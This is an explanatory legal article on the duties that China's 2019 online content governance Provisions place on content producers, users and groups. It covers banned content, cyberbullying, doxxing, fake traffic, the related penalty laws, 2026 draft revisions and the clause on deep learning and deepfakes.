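# Duties of content producers, users and industry bodies under China's 2019 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem

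## Who is bound, what may be posted and how a breach is punished

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem are Chinese rules on what may appear online and how people may behave there. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them as Order No. 5, with 42 articles in eight chapters. They set duties for platforms, content producers, users and, in much softer terms, industry associations.

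The CAC released a draft for comment on 10 September 2019. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, signed the order on 15 December, the CAC published it on 20 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2020. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, compared the draft with the final version and found little substantive change except the removal of the fines. It also described the Provisions as part of a wider policy under Xi Jinping of involving the whole of society in controlling information. That policy helps to explain why a regulation on the internet industry has so many rules for private individuals.

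### Where the Provisions rank

Chinese national legislation has three main tiers. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the central government) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules. The Provisions are a departmental rule, so they must stay within the laws and regulations above them.

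A document's title doesn't reliably show its tier, because both the State Council and its agencies issue "measures" and "provisions". In a commentary published in a collection by 山本 (2021, *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定*), Wu Jinchao, a graduate student at Nihon University, classes documents with such names together as administrative regulations, which puts the Provisions a tier too high. The issuing body is a safer guide, and the CAC alone issued Order No. 5.

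Article 1 of 国家互联网信息办公室's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019) bases the Provisions on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, a State Council regulation of 2000. 方's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* describes the Cybersecurity Law as the main higher law behind China's rules on content. The Standing Committee amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026.

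The Provisions rank as a departmental rule, so they can set out duties in detail but have little power to create punishments of their own. The penalty for a breach is nearly always set out in another document.

### Producer, user or both

Article 41 defines a content producer as an organization or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content, and a user as one that uses an online content service. Neither definition depends on audience size, income or profession, and Wu considers this equal treatment of individuals and organizations a distinguishing feature of the Provisions.

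Someone who reposts a video on a short-video app and then comments under it can be both a producer and a user under the Provisions. Reposting copies and publishes the video, so the person is its producer, and Articles 6 and 7 apply. Article 18 expressly covers replies, so the person is a user when commenting. On the wording of Article 41, they are also the comment's producer, because they made and published its text. The Provisions don't require a choice between the two roles, which depend on what the person does with each item, whatever kind of account they hold.

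Hao's full translation, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, defines a producer as one that "produces, reproduces and releases" content, which suggests that a person must do all three. But the Chinese lists the verbs without a conjunction, and Hao translates the same list in Article 6 with "or". A reposter should assume that copying and publishing content are enough to count as a producer. On the same reading, an agency that writes a post is a producer even if its client publishes it.

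### A check before posting

The place to start is Article 6, the outright ban. It lists eleven kinds of illegal information, which fall into a few groups:

- **The state and its symbols:** opposing the basic principles of the constitution, endangering national security, leaking state secrets, damaging national unity or honour, and mocking or denying the deeds of "heroes and martyrs".
- **Extremism, ethnicity and religion:** promoting terrorism, inciting ethnic hatred, undermining state religious policy, and spreading cults or "feudal superstition".
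- **Public order and crime:** rumours that disturb the economic or social order, obscenity, gambling, violence and incitement to crime.
- **Other people's rights:** insult, defamation and breaches of privacy.

The last item covers anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. Most of the list repeats older law, but Wu compared it with earlier lists and found that the item on heroes and martyrs was new. Wu traced that item to an April 2018 law that protects their names, portraits and reputation.

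Some items in Article 6 have two parts, and a poster should check both. A false report that a local bank has collapsed is a rumour, but the item also refers to disturbing the economic or social order, and a queue of worried depositors would be evidence of that. Other items have only one part, so posting a colleague's medical record infringes privacy whether or not anyone reacts.

A post that passes Article 6 may still fall under Article 7, which lists nine kinds of undesirable information. They include exaggerated headlines, hyped gossip or scandal, sexual suggestion, gore, vulgarity, improper comment on disasters, and incitement to discriminate against groups or regions. Article 7 also covers material that may lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits. A clip of a teenager riding on the roof of a train clearly falls into this category, because it is enough that the content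 *may* have that effect.

The item on headlines covers only exaggerated titles that are "seriously inconsistent" with the content, so a lurid headline over an equally lurid but accurate story does not fall under it. The item on disasters covers improper comments, and an official may judge a comment improper even if it is accurate. Some English summaries make this item look narrower than it is. Hunton, an American law firm, translated the phrase as "inaccurate comments".

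A producer "must not" make, copy or publish Article 6 content, but must "take measures" to "prevent and resist" Article 7 content. The Provisions do not list these measures. A company could reasonably point to headline checks, a second reader for disaster coverage and a record of the content it rejected. It is much less clear what an individual posting from a phone would have to do to comply.

Article 18 extends both duties to users when they post, reply, leave messages or send the live comments that scroll across a video. They must not publish Article 6 content, and they must prevent and resist Article 7 content. They must also interact civilly, express themselves rationally and keep to the platform's user agreement. Users therefore have to read both the Provisions and the platform's terms, which may be stricter.

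Article 19 also requires people who set up or manage chat groups and forum boards to regulate what members post, following the law, the user agreement and the platform's own rules. The CAC's 2017 rules on group chats had already made the person who opens a group responsible for it, as 济宁医学院's *网信办发两规* (2017) reported. Article 19 has no minimum size, so on its face the owner of a family chat has the same duty as the manager of a forum with a million members. Owners breach it by failing to manage the group, for instance by leaving gambling links up after members complain, but they are not treated as the author of every message.

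Articles 5 and 20 encourage conduct without requiring it. Article 5 lists seven kinds of content that the state wants more of, including Xi Jinping Thought, party policy, economic achievements and "socialist core values". Producers don't have to post any of it, but the list still affects how many people see a post, because Article 11 encourages platforms to give the listed content their most visible positions and forbids them to put Article 7 content there. Wu doubted that every item on the list was really law. The item on raising the international influence of Chinese culture seemed to Wu more like a slogan, since individuals in China mostly post on domestic networks that few foreigners read. Article 20 encourages users to report illegal and undesirable content, with no penalty for failing to do so.

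Article 4 puts producers under a general duty to obey the law, respect public order and good morals, and avoid harming national interests, public interests or the rights of others. It adds little that would help a poster judge whether specific content is allowed.

### From breach to consequence

The consequences sit in Chapter VII, and they do not line up neatly with the duties.

| Breach | Article | What follows |
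|---|---|---|
| A producer makes, copies or publishes Article 6 content | 34 | The platform warns, restricts functions, suspends updates or closes the account. It also removes the content, keeps a record and reports to the authorities |
| A producer fails to prevent and resist Article 7 content | Neither 34 nor 38 | No named sanction, though the platform must still act on the content under Article 10 |
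| A user publishes Article 6 content, or fails to prevent and resist Article 7 content | 38, through 18 | The authorities act under "relevant laws and administrative regulations" |
| A group or forum manager neglects the duty to manage | 38, through 19 | The same |
| Anyone breaches the conduct bans in Articles 21 to 25, such as those on faking traffic or invading privacy | 38 | The same |
| Any breach that harms someone or amounts to a crime | 40 | Civil or criminal liability |

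Article 34 requires the platform, a private company, to respond first. It must act "according to law and agreement", so its user agreement helps determine whether a producer gets a warning or loses the account. The article does not set how many warnings must come before closure. The platform's report to the authorities can turn an account problem into an official case.

Article 38 relies on penalties in other laws and sets no fine or period of detention itself. An official who applies it has to find a law or administrative regulation that penalizes the conduct, and a user who receives a penalty should look for the name of that law or regulation in the decision. For serious breaches, Article 39 adds a blacklist that can bar people from online activity.

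The second row of the table is odd because the Provisions, read literally, leave an amateur more exposed to punishment than a professional. A professional video studio that runs a misleading headline breaches Article 7, but neither Article 34 nor Article 38 covers that breach. A viewer who repeats the headline in a comment is a user, and so falls under Article 18 and, through it, Article 38.

In practice the gap is smaller. A studio that posts on someone else's platform is also using an online content service, so an official could treat it as a user and apply Article 18. This is not possible only when a producer publishes solely on its own website. The final clause of Article 40 also covers any breach of the Provisions that falls short of a crime, but here too the penalty must come from other laws and regulations. If no other law punishes a misleading headline of that sort, the breach has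 no official penalty, and the studio's main risk is that the platform hides or deletes the video. Hunton's summary that anyone who violates the Provisions may face administrative, civil or criminal liability is correct but omits this difference.

### The fines that disappeared

China Media Project reports that the September 2019 draft set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations and that the final version dropped them, which left the question of fines "ambiguous". The project gives no reason for the change.

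One possible explanation is the legal ceiling on fines in departmental rules. The Administrative Penalties Law lets a department create a new fine only up to a limit set by the State Council. In 2019 the limits still came from a 1996 State Council notice. They were 1,000 yuan for conduct outside business and 10,000 yuan for business activity, or up to 30,000 yuan if the offender had made illegal gains. Anything higher needed the State Council's approval. The lowest fine in the draft was more than three times the highest of these limits, so the ceiling would have been a serious obstacle to such fines on ordinary producers and users.

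The ceiling explains less where platforms are concerned. A departmental rule may repeat a fine that a higher law already provides, and the Cybersecurity Law of the time already set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for network operators that failed to stop prohibited information, if they refused to correct the failure or the case was serious. The CAC could have kept the same range for platforms by tying it to that law. Perhaps it judged a cross-reference simpler, or wanted one approach for everyone. The ceiling plausibly played a part, but this is an inference, and the CAC may have had other reasons.

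Breaches can still be punished after the deletion, but the penalty now depends on which law an official cites under Article 38 or Article 40.

### How vague is too vague?

The last item in Article 7 covers any other content with an adverse effect on the online "ecosystem". Wu objected in 2021 that this wording is so vague that different people will judge the same content differently, leaving the standard unclear. The Japanese news agency Kyodo had said more broadly in December 2019, in a report that 山本 reprinted, that a wide range of content could become punishable depending on how the party and government interpreted the rules.

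The comparison with Article 6 supports Wu. The catch-all in Article 6 covers only content that laws or administrative regulations already prohibit, so a careful lawyer could in principle list everything it covers. The catch-all in Article 7 refers to no other text, so a producer has only the eight preceding examples as a guide, and some of their terms, such as "vulgar" and "improper", are themselves matters of opinion.

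The closest thing to an official answer came before the criticism. In a December 2019 interview quoted by China Media Project, an unnamed CAC official said the Provisions "clarify the concrete scope" of encouraged, illegal and harmful information. That is fair for much of the two lists, where a producer can check, for example, whether gore is covered. But it doesn't answer Wu's point, because a residual category exists to catch what the list leaves out. The weak sanctions for Article 7 make this vagueness less serious. Because the duty carries no fine of its own, it mostly gives platforms room to remove content, and producers lose reach as a result.

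### The 2026 draft revision of the Measures

The weak sanctions may not last. On 3 July 2026 the CAC opened a second public consultation on a rewritten version of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, the State Council regulation on which the Provisions are partly based (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft expands the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and brings together duties now scattered across dozens of sector rules.

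The main change for producers and users is that the basic ban on illegal posts by individuals would appear in a State Council regulation as well as in a lower-ranking departmental rule. The existing Measures address their list of banned content to service providers, but Article 24 of the draft addresses it to users too. Because Article 38 of the Provisions already refers to "administrative regulations", any penalty for users in the new Measures could apply through it without amending the Provisions. The State Council also has more freedom than the CAC to set fines.

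The draft would change the list of banned content. Instead of the rumours listed in Article 6 of the Provisions, it lists "false or misleading information" that disturbs economic and social order, which could include a true but slanted post. It also adds incitement to illegal assembly, attacks on the honour of soldiers and veterans, and infringement of personal information and intellectual property rights.

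Article 25 of the draft puts the duty to prevent and resist undesirable information on service providers. Its examples, which differ from those in Article 7 of the Provisions, are hype about major policies, sudden incidents and major cases, and content that may harm minors. It does not name ordinary users. Operators of influential public accounts, however, would be banned from making or spreading such content, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. Their current duty is only to "prevent and resist" it. Large accounts that now treat the items on headlines and scandals as matters of style would have to treat them as prohibitions, which would make the vagueness Wu complains about a much more serious problem.

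The draft revision of China's internet information services rules would also expand the measures against accounts. Platforms that find banned content would have to delete it and could limit an account's functions and its right to earn money. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists a bar on registering new accounts among the added measures, along with closer links to the Administrative Penalties Law.

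The CAC is raising some narrower rules to a higher legal rank in the same way. CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) explains that the CAC's draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law, published on 29 July 2026, builds on a departmental rule in force since August 2024.

Comments on the draft Measures closed on 2 August 2026. Later that month, *出入国管理に関する規定* (射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese law firm's newsletter, still listed them among drafts, and they do not appear to have been adopted by early December. Adoption may not be quick. When the CAC released an earlier draft revision, the South China Morning Post's *Beijing updates internet regulation to include a wide swathe of services* reported that new rules would soon replace the then 20-year-old ones, which are still in force. For now, any penalty for a breach under Article 38 has to come from those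 older rules or another existing law.

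## Cyberbullying, doxxing, fake traffic and fake accounts

Articles 21, 22, 24 and 25 of the Provisions ban types of behaviour by users, producers and platforms. Article 38 leaves the penalty to other laws, and it is often harder to find the law that applies than to decide whether the behaviour is banned.

### Article 21: attacks on other people

When the CAC issued the Provisions, China Daily reported that they prohibited "cyberbullying" and "human flesh searches", the Chinese expression for doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment). The Shanghai news site SHINE had reported in *Internet watchdog solicits public opinion on draft Internet management regulation* that the September 2019 draft prohibited "doxxing". Article 21 of the final text uses neither term, but lists insult, defamation, threats, spreading rumours and invasion of privacy, followed by "and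 other unlawful acts".

A violation requires proof that the person used the internet or related technology, committed one of these unlawful acts, and harmed someone else's lawful rights. Posting a former partner's therapy notes meets all three requirements. A furious review of a café's coffee does not, provided the customer actually drank the coffee and the review discusses only the coffee.

Most penalties come from the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which police apply to misconduct too minor to be a crime. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 50 covers threats, public insults, the spreading of private matters and defamation through invented facts. Article 29 covers rumours, but only if the person spread them deliberately and disturbed public order.

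Article 246 of the Criminal Law punishes serious cases of insult or defamation with up to three years in prison, though the victim normally has to bring the prosecution. A 2013 judicial interpretation treats defamation as serious once a post reaches 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The victim can also sue under the Civil Code for removal, an apology and damages.

### A pile-on of lawful posts

Article 21 provides no way to treat a set of individually lawful posts as unlawful because of their combined effect. Suppose 2,000 people reply to a woman's video with some version of "you should be ashamed of yourself". She may suffer badly, and most people would call it cyberbullying, but nobody has threatened her, invented a fact or revealed anything private, and a mild rebuke is hardly an insult in law.

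Article 50 of the Punishments Law doesn't solve this either. It covers repeated obscene, insulting or threatening messages that disrupt someone's life, but it applies to each sender's conduct separately, so it doesn't cover forty people who each send one mild message.

It makes more sense to look for whoever is behind the crowd. Somebody may have posted the woman's address, made up the accusation that started it, or run several hundred of the accounts. Under Article 17 of the Punishments Law, anyone who incites a violation is punished according to the act they incited. An organizer can therefore be punished for calling for abuse, but not for merely asking followers to complain politely.

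The 2024 Provisions on the Governance of Online Violence Information, in force since 1 August 2024, fill part of the gap. They define online violence information as undesirable as well as illegal content posted in a concentrated way against an individual, including accusations, mockery and belittling remarks that affect the person's health. A pile-on can therefore meet the definition even if none of the posts is punishable. The duties fall mainly on platforms, which must watch for such attacks, deal with them and offer the target protection. Legal scholar Liu Deliang, quoted by Red Star News reporters 付 and 刘, welcomed these duties because earlier laws on online violence did not give enough practical detail.

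So the woman has a good argument for asking the platform to hide the replies, but a poor one for asking the police to punish the people who wrote them.

### Where criticism ends and insult begins

In September 2023 the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued joint guidance on punishing online violence, telling officials to concentrate on repeat offenders and those who start, organize or maliciously inflame an attack. The guidance also makes two distinctions to protect ordinary speech, both of which were in the draft described by Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai magazine.

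Someone who reports a crime or misconduct online does not commit defamation unless they invented the facts or knowingly spread facts that someone else invented. A parent who wrongly accuses a headteacher of taking bribes, after seeing payments that looked suspicious, therefore does not commit defamation. Biased or overheated comment and criticism is not insult unless it amounts to wanton abuse or malicious denigration. For example, "This headteacher is a disgrace and should resign" is criticism, but a string of obscenities about the headteacher's family is abuse.

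Much sarcasm and ridicule falls in between. Zheng Jingjing told Xinmin Weekly that courts also consider whether the poster meant to cause harm, and the magazine called for more tolerance of borderline remarks and of people who just follow the crowd. The guidance deals with offences and crimes, so the mistaken parent could still lose a civil claim for carelessly damaging the headteacher's reputation.

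Under Article 997 of the Civil Code, victims may ask a court to order the conduct to stop without waiting for a trial if the harm is urgent and hard to repair. Zhu Wei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that victims ask for these orders but courts are reluctant to grant them. Asking the platform to delete the content will often be quicker.

### An invented case: an address in a group of 500

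After a row over a parking space, a man finds the other driver's name, home address and phone number and posts them in a 500-person chat group with the message "Go and say hello."

He has breached Article 21 by using the internet to expose private details and harm the driver's rights. Article 46 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) also forbids illegally giving personal information to others, and the law defines personal information to include addresses and phone numbers. Until the end of 2025, that law set its own fine for this offence, which was up to 1 million yuan if the offender had made no money. The amended Article 71 instead refers the police to other laws, so older compliance guides give the wrong figure.

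The police now have two provisions to choose from, and the choice matters a great deal:

- **Spreading private matters (Punishments Law, Article 50):** up to five days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. In more serious cases it is five to ten days, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan.
- **Illegally providing personal information (Punishments Law, Article 56):** ten to fifteen days' detention, or up to five days in minor cases. The article has no fine, though another authority may impose one under a different law.

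If the man deletes the post within minutes and the driver forgives him, Article 20 allows a lighter penalty or none. If strangers turn up at the driver's door, a penalty of ten days or more becomes realistic. The figure of 500 members helps show how far the information spread, but it is not a legal threshold. A criminal charge over one address is unlikely, because the lowest numerical threshold for the crime of infringing personal information is 50 items, and that applies only to especially sensitive data such as a person's movements. The risk is greater if he knew that someone planned to use the address for a crime, or if he organized a wider doxxing campaign, which the 2023 guidance singles out.

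The result would be different if he had created the group for doxxing. Under Article 68 of the Cybersecurity Law, police can detain for up to five days anyone who sets up a group for illegal activities, and can also fine them 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine for creating such a group can be a hundred times the maximum for spreading private matters in it. Article 19 of the Provisions separately covers the duties of an ordinary group's manager.

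The best-known real case of recent years had no such outcome. In March 2025, the 13-year-old daughter of a vice-president of the search company Baidu posted other people's personal details after an online argument. Many people suspected that the details came from Baidu's user data. Baidu denied this and said the details came from leaked databases overseas, and the executive apologized. The Punishments Law does not allow penalties for children under 14, although police must order their guardians to discipline them strictly. Neither the apology nor Baidu's denial relied on the Provisions.

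### Article 22: paid posting and deletion

Article 22 forbids publishing or deleting information, or otherwise interfering with how it appears, in order to harm others' lawful rights or make an unlawful gain. The ban covers an agency that charges a restaurant 3,000 yuan to remove honest bad reviews by filing false complaints. A restaurant owner who reports a fake review through the platform's complaints page does not violate it, because the report harms no one's lawful rights and brings no unlawful gain.

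The main criminal risk is a conviction for illegal business operation. Under the 2013 interpretation, charging to delete posts can be a crime whether the posts are true or false, but charging to publish them is a crime only if the seller knows the content is false. The threshold is 50,000 yuan in turnover or 20,000 yuan in illegal gains for an individual, and 150,000 yuan in turnover or 50,000 yuan in illegal gains for a company.

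Conventus Law describes a Hangzhou case in which a man named Yang and his companies ran a "water army", a network of paid posters, from September 2019 to May 2022. They used more than 1,200 accounts to post over 240,000 items praising films, games and products, which brought in revenue of more than 8.96 million yuan. They also earned more than 190,000 yuan by using complaints to get posts removed. A criminal court convicted them of illegal business operation over the paid deletion, which brought in far less than the posting.

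Prosecutors also brought a civil public interest suit. The Hangzhou Internet Court ordered a public apology in state-level media, deletion of the false posts, cancellation of the accounts and 1 million yuan in damages, or about 11 per cent of the revenue. The court treated faked traffic, false registration and manipulated accounts as forms of false information, in language very close to Articles 22 and 24. Conventus Law does not report that the court cited either article, and points instead to tort liability and a decision on online falsehoods by Zhejiang's provincial legislature.

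### Article 24: traffic and accounts

Article 24 bans faking traffic, hijacking traffic, falsely registering accounts, illegally trading accounts and manipulating user accounts, whether by hand or by software. The conduct must disrupt the online "ecosystem", but the ban applies even if no injured person is identified. The standard example is a room full of phones clicking on one video. The ban does not cover paying the platform to show the video to more people, because those viewers are real.

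The article also doesn't cover every deceptive way of attracting viewers. According to Conventus Law, police in Chengdu detained two account operators in April 2025 over staged videos of men declaring their love to other men on the subway. This was not traffic falsification, because the views were real, so police relied on the fabrication of the content.

The Interim Provisions on Online Anti-Unfair Competition, which the market regulator issued in 2024, contain the detailed rules for businesses. Article 9 prohibits deceiving consumers with invented follower, click, like or view counts. It also covers coupons or cash offered in return for likes or specified good reviews, which many small shops would regard as ordinary promotion. Article 12 prohibits hijacking traffic in a way that disrupts another business's service, though officials must consider whether the conduct helps innovation. Hijacking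 that interferes with someone else's network can also bring heavier penalties under the Cybersecurity Law.

A blogger can legally sell a public account if the transfer goes through the platform. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided Through Official Accounts of Internet* (2021), the operator applies to the platform, which checks the new operator's identity and publishes the change. The same rules prohibit hoarding accounts and trading them illegally, such as by selling the password in a private chat. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 sets a fine for illegal account sales.

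A private individual who buys followers out of vanity is harder to punish, because competition law applies to businesses and none of the laws above sets an obvious fine for that buyer. The platform is likely to remove the followers or restrict the account instead.

### An invented case: a shop buys 10,000 followers

A kitchenware shop pays 800 yuan for 10,000 followers, all software-run accounts, and then advertises itself as "trusted by 10,000 fans".

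The purchase is traffic falsification under Article 24 of the Provisions. It is also false commercial promotion under competition law, because the shop uses the number to impress customers. Under the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in effect since October 2025, the fine is up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases it is 1 million to 2 million yuan, and the shop may also lose its business licence. The minimum fine under the earlier version was 200,000 yuan, 250 times what this shop paid. Under the Administrative Penalties Law, the shop may avoid a fine if this is its first offence, the effects are minor and it corrects the problem promptly. The 2024 rules still cite the competition law's old article numbers, so an official or lawyer should check them against the revised text.

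The seller could face the same range of fines for helping to deceive customers, and a further fine if it bought the accounts illegally.

A shop that buys fake followers also cannot expect help from a court if they never arrive. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court considered a case in which a seller of fake clicks sued the buyer for an unpaid fee of 30,743 yuan. The court held the contract void as contrary to public order and good morals, and it confiscated both sides' gains, 16,130 yuan from the seller and 30,743 yuan from the buyer. The ruling predates the Provisions, so it rests on general contract and civil law.

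### Article 25: party and state symbols in marketing

Article 25 prohibits online marketing that breaks another law or rule and uses the party flag or emblem, the national flag, emblem or anthem, or the name of a major state event, state body or official. A livestream that sells liquor as "specially supplied to government offices" is an obvious breach. An ordinary "National Day sale" is not covered, because it uses the date but breaks no other rule.

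Article 9 of the Advertising Law bans national symbols and the names of state bodies or their staff from advertisements. It does not mention the party flag or emblem, so an official would need another basis to fine an advertiser for using them, perhaps the same article's ban on advertising that offends good social morals. A seller who poses as an official to deceive people also risks detention under Article 62 of the Punishments Law.

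These are now the main penalties for breaking the four bans. The police may choose whether to add a fine listed after "plus".

| Conduct | Law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, defamation, threats or spreading private matters | Punishments Law, Art. 50 | Up to 5 days' detention or 1,000 yuan; if more serious, 5–10 days, plus up to 1,000 yuan |
| Illegally providing personal information | Punishments Law, Art. 56 | 10–15 days; up to 5 days if minor |
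| Rumours that disturb public order | Punishments Law, Art. 29 | 5–10 days, plus up to 1,000 yuan; if minor, up to 5 days or 1,000 yuan |
| Setting up a group or website for illegal acts | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 68 | Up to 5 days, plus 10,000–100,000 yuan; if more serious, 5–15 days, plus 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Interfering with others' networks or supplying tools for it | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 66 | Up to 5 days, plus 50,000–500,000 yuan; if more serious, 5–15 days, plus 100,000–1 million yuan |
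| Fake figures in commercial promotion | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Up to 1 million yuan; 1–2 million if serious |
| Illegal sale of accounts | Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, Art. 44 | 1–10 times the gains, or up to 200,000 yuan if these are below 20,000; also up to 15 days' detention if serious |
| Advertising with national symbols or names of state bodies | Advertising Law, Art. 57 | 200,000–1 million yuan |

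### Agencies that manage creators

Multi-channel networks organize much of this conduct. These agencies plan, produce and promote content for creators' accounts. The CAC and four other departments adopted rules for them on 29 May 2026, effective 1 September. 央视新闻 reported that agencies must register this line of business, appoint a head of content management and set up a suitable team. They must also verify who runs each account, and platforms must show the agency's name on the account's page, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Internet Information Office and four other departments jointly published*, which reprints the CAC's announcement. This lets viewers see when apparently independent reviewers belong to the same agency.

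The rules list eleven prohibited activities, which Net Influencer says include making up topics to confuse the public and recycling old news in misleading ways. Article 17 bars agencies and their contracted creators from organizing, inciting, taking part in or assisting unlawful activity connected with online violence. Experts cited by 央视新闻 think "assisting" could cover doxxing tutorials and abuse written for hire. The article covers only unlawful activity, so it doesn't make it an offence for many users to post mild rebukes of the same person.

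An agency that manipulates accounts or fakes traffic faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to 贵州广播电视台's *多娃彩妞来普法 动静说法Q&A* (2026), a legal explainer from Guizhou's provincial broadcaster. In 2021 the State Council raised the usual ceiling for fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, which gave the CAC room for a penalty that it lacked in 2019. Platforms can also respond with warnings, suspended income, account closure and blacklisting, according to CADE's *China introduces new rules for online content distribution services*.

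### The draft cybercrime law

The Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law on 31 January 2026 that would attach a direct penalty to several of these bans. Article 27 prohibits charging to delete information or make it hard to find. Article 28 covers fake comments, reposts and likes from bulk-controlled accounts, as well as other fake traffic. The fine would be one to ten times the gains, or up to 500,000 yuan where the gains are below 50,000 yuan, with up to fifteen days' detention in serious cases. Because the articles apply to "any individual or organization", they could reach private individuals who buy fake traffic out of vanity, whom competition law does not cover.

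Under the draft, provincial authorities could issue protection orders for victims of online violence, which platforms would have to carry out, and city police could formally warn the attackers. The draft doesn't define online violence, so it is unclear whether 2,000 mild rebukes would qualify.

Human Rights Watch's *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance* called on governments to press Beijing to scrap the bill. The organization argues that offences such as "disrupting online order" are vague enough to punish legitimate speech, that stricter identity checks would further erode anonymity, and that blacklists and exit bans lack proper means of appeal. In its explanatory note, the ministry argues that the law is needed because punishing individual cases after the event has not been enough, and because the authorities often lack a clear legal basis for acting against businesses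 that supply cybercriminals with accounts, traffic and payment services.

The patchwork of penalties for Article 24 supports the ministry's point about the missing legal basis, but that point doesn't explain all of Article 28. The article's ban on likes from bulk-controlled accounts is fairly precise, but its ban on posting information "contrary to public order and good morals" to earn traffic or advertising income could cover almost any provocative creator who makes money. Human Rights Watch is right about this provision. However, the maximum fine of 5 million yuan it cites applies to telecom, financial and internet service providers that fail in their duties, not to ordinary users.

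The text is still a ministry's consultation draft and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Officials cannot use it under Article 38 until the legislature passes it.

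## The clause on deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies

Article 23 is the only conduct ban in the Provisions that names particular technologies. The Chinese text from the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) bars users, producers and platforms from using "deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies and new applications" for activities that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, software learns patterns from large amounts of data. People can use it to put one person's face on another's body or copy a voice from a short recording.

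### What the words cover

The three groups include nearly everyone who posts, reads or hosts content, but they do not clearly include a company that only writes software, such as a developer that licenses a face-swap model to an app and publishes nothing itself.

The list of technologies is open-ended, and the Provisions do not define "new". Someone who forges a photograph with twenty-year-old editing software could argue that Article 23 doesn't apply. Even if that argument succeeded, it would help them little, because whichever law bans the forgery would still apply.

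"Activities" is broader than content, so the article can reach a scam in a private video call as well as a public post.

Most cases depend on the final condition, which is that the activity must already be illegal under a law or a State Council regulation. A ban in a departmental rule is not enough. Article 25, on party and state symbols, is looser because it refers to marketing that breaks laws or rules. Given its final condition, Article 23 forbids nothing that was lawful before it took effect. A studio that makes an actor look younger with the actor's consent does not breach it, however realistic the result. But if the legislature bans a new activity, Article 23 automatically covers the use of AI for it from the same day.

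Article 23 does not ban deepfakes, but most readers of the official news summary would conclude that China had banned them. China Daily reported that the regulation prohibited users, producers and platforms from engaging in "deepfakes and other illegal activities", which could also be read as covering only illegal deepfakes.

### Is the clause redundant?

Without Article 23, every act it covers would still be illegal and carry the same penalty, because Article 38 leaves punishment to other laws. Article 6 also applies to illegal content regardless of how it was made.

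One reply is that the clause removes an excuse. The seller of a fake celebrity endorsement might claim that software, not the seller, produced the words, and that no statute mentions such software. Few courts would accept this, but the clause's explicit wording may help a platform moderator assess an unfamiliar tool.

The clause's terms "deep learning" and "virtual reality" reappear in the definition of deep synthesis in the rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two ministries put into force on 10 January 2023. The CAC had already used both terms in rules on audio and video a month before it signed the 2019 Provisions. The 2023 rules cite three laws and one State Council regulation as their basis, but not the 2019 Provisions.

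A third possible use of Article 23 is to give access to the Article 39 blacklist, a sanction that many of the underlying laws lack. Article 6 or Article 21 would lead to the blacklist anyway for most harmful deepfakes. Article 23 is redundant as a prohibition and is mainly useful as a warning.

### From face-swap apps to a duty to label

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, dates the public concern to February 2019. An internet user known as "Face Change Bro" had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with Yang Mi's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and the user removed it within two days and apologized. In April a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using information technology to fabricate someone's likeness, and the ban is now in Article 1019 of the Civil Code.

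Zao, an app that let anyone swap faces, followed in August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Sheehan thinks the November 2019 rules on audio and video were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. He doesn't trace Article 23 to the app, but the article's date and the wording it shares with the November rules make a common origin likely. In a question-and-answer text on those rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室) said deepfakes were increasing existing risks. China then had 759 million online video users.

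The November rules, which took effect two months before the Provisions, did create new duties. Under Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules, anyone who uses deep learning or virtual reality to make, publish or spread "non-genuine" audio or video must label it conspicuously. Nobody may use these technologies for fake news. A platform that finds an unlabelled clip must stop transmitting it until it is labelled.

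If a man puts his own face on a film hero with the studio's permission and posts the clip without a label, he breaks the November rules but not Article 23, because no law or State Council regulation bans the clip. The November rules were too vague. They did not define "non-genuine", so it was unclear whether a singer had to label a recording after software corrected a few notes.

### What to do before posting AI-made content

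Most of the detail is now in two later sets of rules. The 2023 provisions cover "deep synthesis", which includes AI-written text, speech, face-swaps, image enhancement and virtual scenes. Tencent's research institute had promoted the term in 2020 as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, add a duty for the person who posts.

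1. **Check the content as if a person had made it by hand.** If Article 6 or another law bans it, no label will make it lawful.
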